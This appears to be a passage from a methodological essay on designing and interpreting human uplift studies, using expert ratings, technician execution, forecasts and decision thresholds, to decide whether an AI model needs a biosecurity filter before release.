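Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to choose safe tasks that can stand in for dangerous ones. Researchers would describe each task with 18 numbers, for features such as its complexity and the expertise it needs, and calculate how similar a safe task is to a dangerous one. A statistical model would then predict whether uplift on the safe task is a good guide to uplift on the dangerous one.

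Fitting that statistical model, however, would require measuring uplift on many dangerous tasks, which researchers were trying to avoid. In the worked example, the dangerous task is itself a written plan. The standard of proof is also unclear, because in the main text a safe task must explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, while in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which would explain only 6%. Researchers would need about 123 pairs of tasks, with uplift measured on both tasks in each pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak.

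With the example values Vaccaro and colleagues chose, a safe task with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being a good guide, and one with a similarity of zero has a 68% chance. They present the values only as an illustration, but the results show how little researchers can learn from the method until they have real data. Testing whether uplift on paper predicts uplift in harmless physical work is more practical and leaves less to judgement.

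### Substitutes for a real attack

The team selects 40 pairs of plans for harmless projects, each pairing a plan from the AI group with one from the internet group that experts gave about the same chance of success. Technicians who don't know who had AI physically carry out the plans exactly as written. If the two groups' plans work equally often, the experts' estimates mean the same thing in both groups. If 60% of the internet group's plans work and only 30% of the AI group's do, the experts overrated the AI group's plans for a reason the style check may have missed. With 40 pairs, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

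To apply this result to dangerous projects, the team must assume that AI helps with them in much the same way, which may not be true. If good public information about a dangerous project is scarce, the model may contain little information about it, or it may contain information that the internet group can't easily find.

Technicians also have skills that novices lack, so this check shows whether the plans are sound, not whether the people who wrote them could carry them out. Finding that out would require a trial in which novices do the work themselves. It would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%, making it about as large as Active Site's. Far fewer people completed the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial than the researchers had expected, so they suggest running larger pilot studies first to estimate success rates.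 Developers could share the cost of such a trial. Reflection AI has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

The team can also calibrate the expert ratings against the technicians' results, which show how accurate the experts are. Suppose that, in both groups, plans the experts rate 60% likely to work succeed 30% of the time, and plans they rate 20% likely to work succeed 10% of the time. The team can correct for this overconfidence by halving the experts' estimates, which reduces an estimated uplift of eight percentage points to four.

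The team could apply the same correction to the dangerous plans if it assumes that experts are equally overconfident about work that nobody will carry out. It can partly check this assumption by comparing the harmless projects with one another. If experts are twice as confident as they should be about one project and accurate about the next, the team has no good reason to expect a single correction to work for the dangerous plans.

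**Forecasts compared with trial outcomes.** Neither of these methods shows how much more harm would follow if more people had the skills. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it completed the core tasks. The median forecast probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, and to 1.3% when forecasters imagined that half of the participants succeeded.

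A developer can use those numbers to roughly convert a trial result into a risk. But researchers can check only the forecasts of trial results. They can't tell from one year whether 0.3% or 0.7% was the better estimate of an outbreak's probability, because outbreaks are so rare. To rely on the outbreak forecasts, they must assume that people who predict trials well also predict outbreaks well.

The 15 people who best predicted the Active Site results had originally given a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. The middle half of all answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, so this difference is small. Knowing who predicted the trial well therefore helps little in estimating how likely an outbreak is.

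### Decision

The developer's threshold should reflect the costs of both possible mistakes. Suppose the developer and its outside reviewers judge that releasing a dangerous model without the filter would do 20 times as much harm as filtering a safe one. Adding the filter is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds:

1 / (1 + 20) = 4.8%

This is why the study has to rule out an uplift of 10 points with 95% confidence. If the first mistake were only four times as harmful as the other, the cut-off would be 20%, and 80% confidence would be enough. Treating confidence as a probability in this way is reasonable only if the team had no strong expectation beforehand.

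With 20 projects, the rule would apply the filter 95% of the time to a model with a true uplift of exactly 10 points. It would also apply the filter about 9% of the time to a model with no uplift, and more than half the time to one with an uplift of five points. The developer should publish these error rates with the threshold, so that people who would lose access can see how often the rule will restrict a model whose true uplift is below the threshold.

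Vaccaro and colleagues have similar priorities. They want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and they want equivalence tests before anyone claims that a model is safe. They also use the ordinary significance threshold of 0.05, not the stricter one in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

The measure Vaccaro and colleagues prefer, the AI group's performance divided by the control group's, is less suitable. They argue that this ratio allows comparisons between studies that use different scales, but it depends on where a scale starts. If the control group averages 2 and the AI group averages 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, the ratio is 2. On a scale from 1 to 11, the same judgements become 3 and 5, and the ratio falls to 1.67. The ratio is infinite if someone in the AI group succeeds and nobody in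 the control group does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has made something newly possible, but one success among 100 people with AI and none among 100 without it could easily be chance.

The developer also has to explain why it chose 10 points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for relying on "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material, and recommends a quantitative threshold. Setting a threshold without justifying it would be only a small improvement. The team could ask forecasters how much extra harm they would expect from an uplift of five, 10 or 15 points. It should also check whether its study could support a stricter threshold. With its current sample, the study could rule out an uplift of five points only if people with AI did slightly worse than people without it, so the team would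 need a larger sample.

Salaudeen and colleagues advise decision-makers to set their tolerance for risk first, mark where the evidence is weak, and demand stronger evidence when more harm is possible. They recommend then reviewing the evidence with outsiders and publishing the decision and the reasons for it. Outsiders are especially important here because the developer loses business if it adds the filter, while the public would bear most of the harm from an attack. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a secure register of study plans, which would record the threshold without revealing sensitive methods.

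After release, specialists review 500 blocked questions, and outside testers try to get around the filter. If most of the questions are harmless and the testers succeed within an afternoon, the developer should change the filter, even if the study measured uplift perfectly.

### Keeping up with new models

One objection is that collecting all this evidence would take too long. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that models improve from week to week, while a large study with human participants can take months.

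However, much of the evidence is about the measure rather than the model, so the developer can reuse the projects and what it has learned about the experts' accuracy. For the next model, it would need new participants and another style check, because the new model may write differently. It should also have technicians carry out a few of the new plans, in case the experts misjudge them in ways they didn't before. In the meantime, the developer could release the model with the filter and use the study to decide whether to remove the filter.

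Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a statistical model fitted to earlier trials. There are too few trials for this. Their table of public studies contains nine uplift ratios from five studies with different tasks. Claude Opus 4 has a ratio of 2.5 in one study and 1.82 in another, and its benchmark scores can't explain the difference because they are the same in both.

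A simpler approach is to have each new model write plans for the 20 projects by itself and compare them with the plans of a model already tested in the full study. If the new plans are no better, the earlier result probably still holds, although people may find the new model easier to work with. If they are clearly better, the developer should run the study again.

### Why a full evidence profile is not enough

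Another correct objection is that collecting evidence from all five sources doesn't amount to an argument. A team could have specialists review the projects, count how many messages people sent, report good agreement between graders, show that scientists outscore novices and compare the actual pass rate with the expected one. It still wouldn't know whether the uplift came from fluent writing.

Salaudeen and colleagues describe validity as a process rather than a checklist. To decide whether the evidence is good enough, the team has to say which assumption each result tests and what would have counted against that assumption. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, advise researchers to concentrate on the weakest points in the argument.

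*AgentStripes* (2026) follows this approach. It proposes a maturity rating for AI agents, sets out all four of Kane's inferences for the rating, and states that it has evidence for only parts of two of them, scoring and generalisation. It also says that a later study should look for a correlation between higher ratings and fewer failures, and gives 0.3 as the smallest correlation that would matter. Readers can therefore see that nobody has yet shown that the rating is a sound basis for decisions.

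Researchers can also grade the strength of the evidence instead of just recording that it exists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the construct validity of each study it reviews as reasonable, to be treated with caution, or insufficient. One condition for a "reasonable" rating is that the researchers tested or addressed other explanations for their result. A count of messages wouldn't meet this condition, but the style check would help a study meet it.

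When one inference fails, the study may still support a narrower claim. The *Principles* template for such claims includes the participants, the kind of AI access, the effect size, the comparison group and the period. In the invented study, the claim might be that two days' access to the model raised experts' estimates of untrained adults' plans by four points compared with the internet alone (90% confidence interval −1.5 to 9.5). If the technicians' check had failed, the developer could still claim this, but not that the model is safe to release without the filter.

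### What to collect first

A team that can't afford everything should collect evidence roughly in this order:

1. **The decision, threshold, error costs and expected result.** Writing these down costs almost nothing, and nobody can do it credibly after seeing the data.
2. **The style check.** For $19,000, it could explain away the whole uplift or reveal an uplift that graders had missed because they distrust polished writing.
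3. **A wide range of projects.** Ten projects would cost about half as much as 20, and the developer could leave off the filter if the observed uplift was below 3.8 points instead of 4.5.
4. **A random sample of chat logs.** These can reveal refusals, bad advice and misunderstood instructions, any of which would change what the result means.
5. **Technicians carrying out some of the plans.** Even ten pairs, for about $34,000, would show whether plans that experts rate highly usually fail.
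6. **A trial in which novices do harmless laboratory work.** This is the best evidence on the list, but few developers could afford to run one for every model.

Kane's advice to test the most doubtful assumption first would put the physical checks at the top. They come later here because they cost more and because the style check may show that there is no uplift left to explain. A developer that wants to remove safeguards from a very capable model should move them to second place, since a mistake would do much more harm.

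The developer could save money most easily on measuring agreement between graders. If a second expert read only a quarter of the plans, the study would cost $45,000 less, and the developer could still measure how closely the experts agreed. If experts' random errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest observed uplift at which the model passes would fall by only about 0.1 points. The savings would pay for the style check, the experts' think-aloud sessions and the coding of the chat logs.
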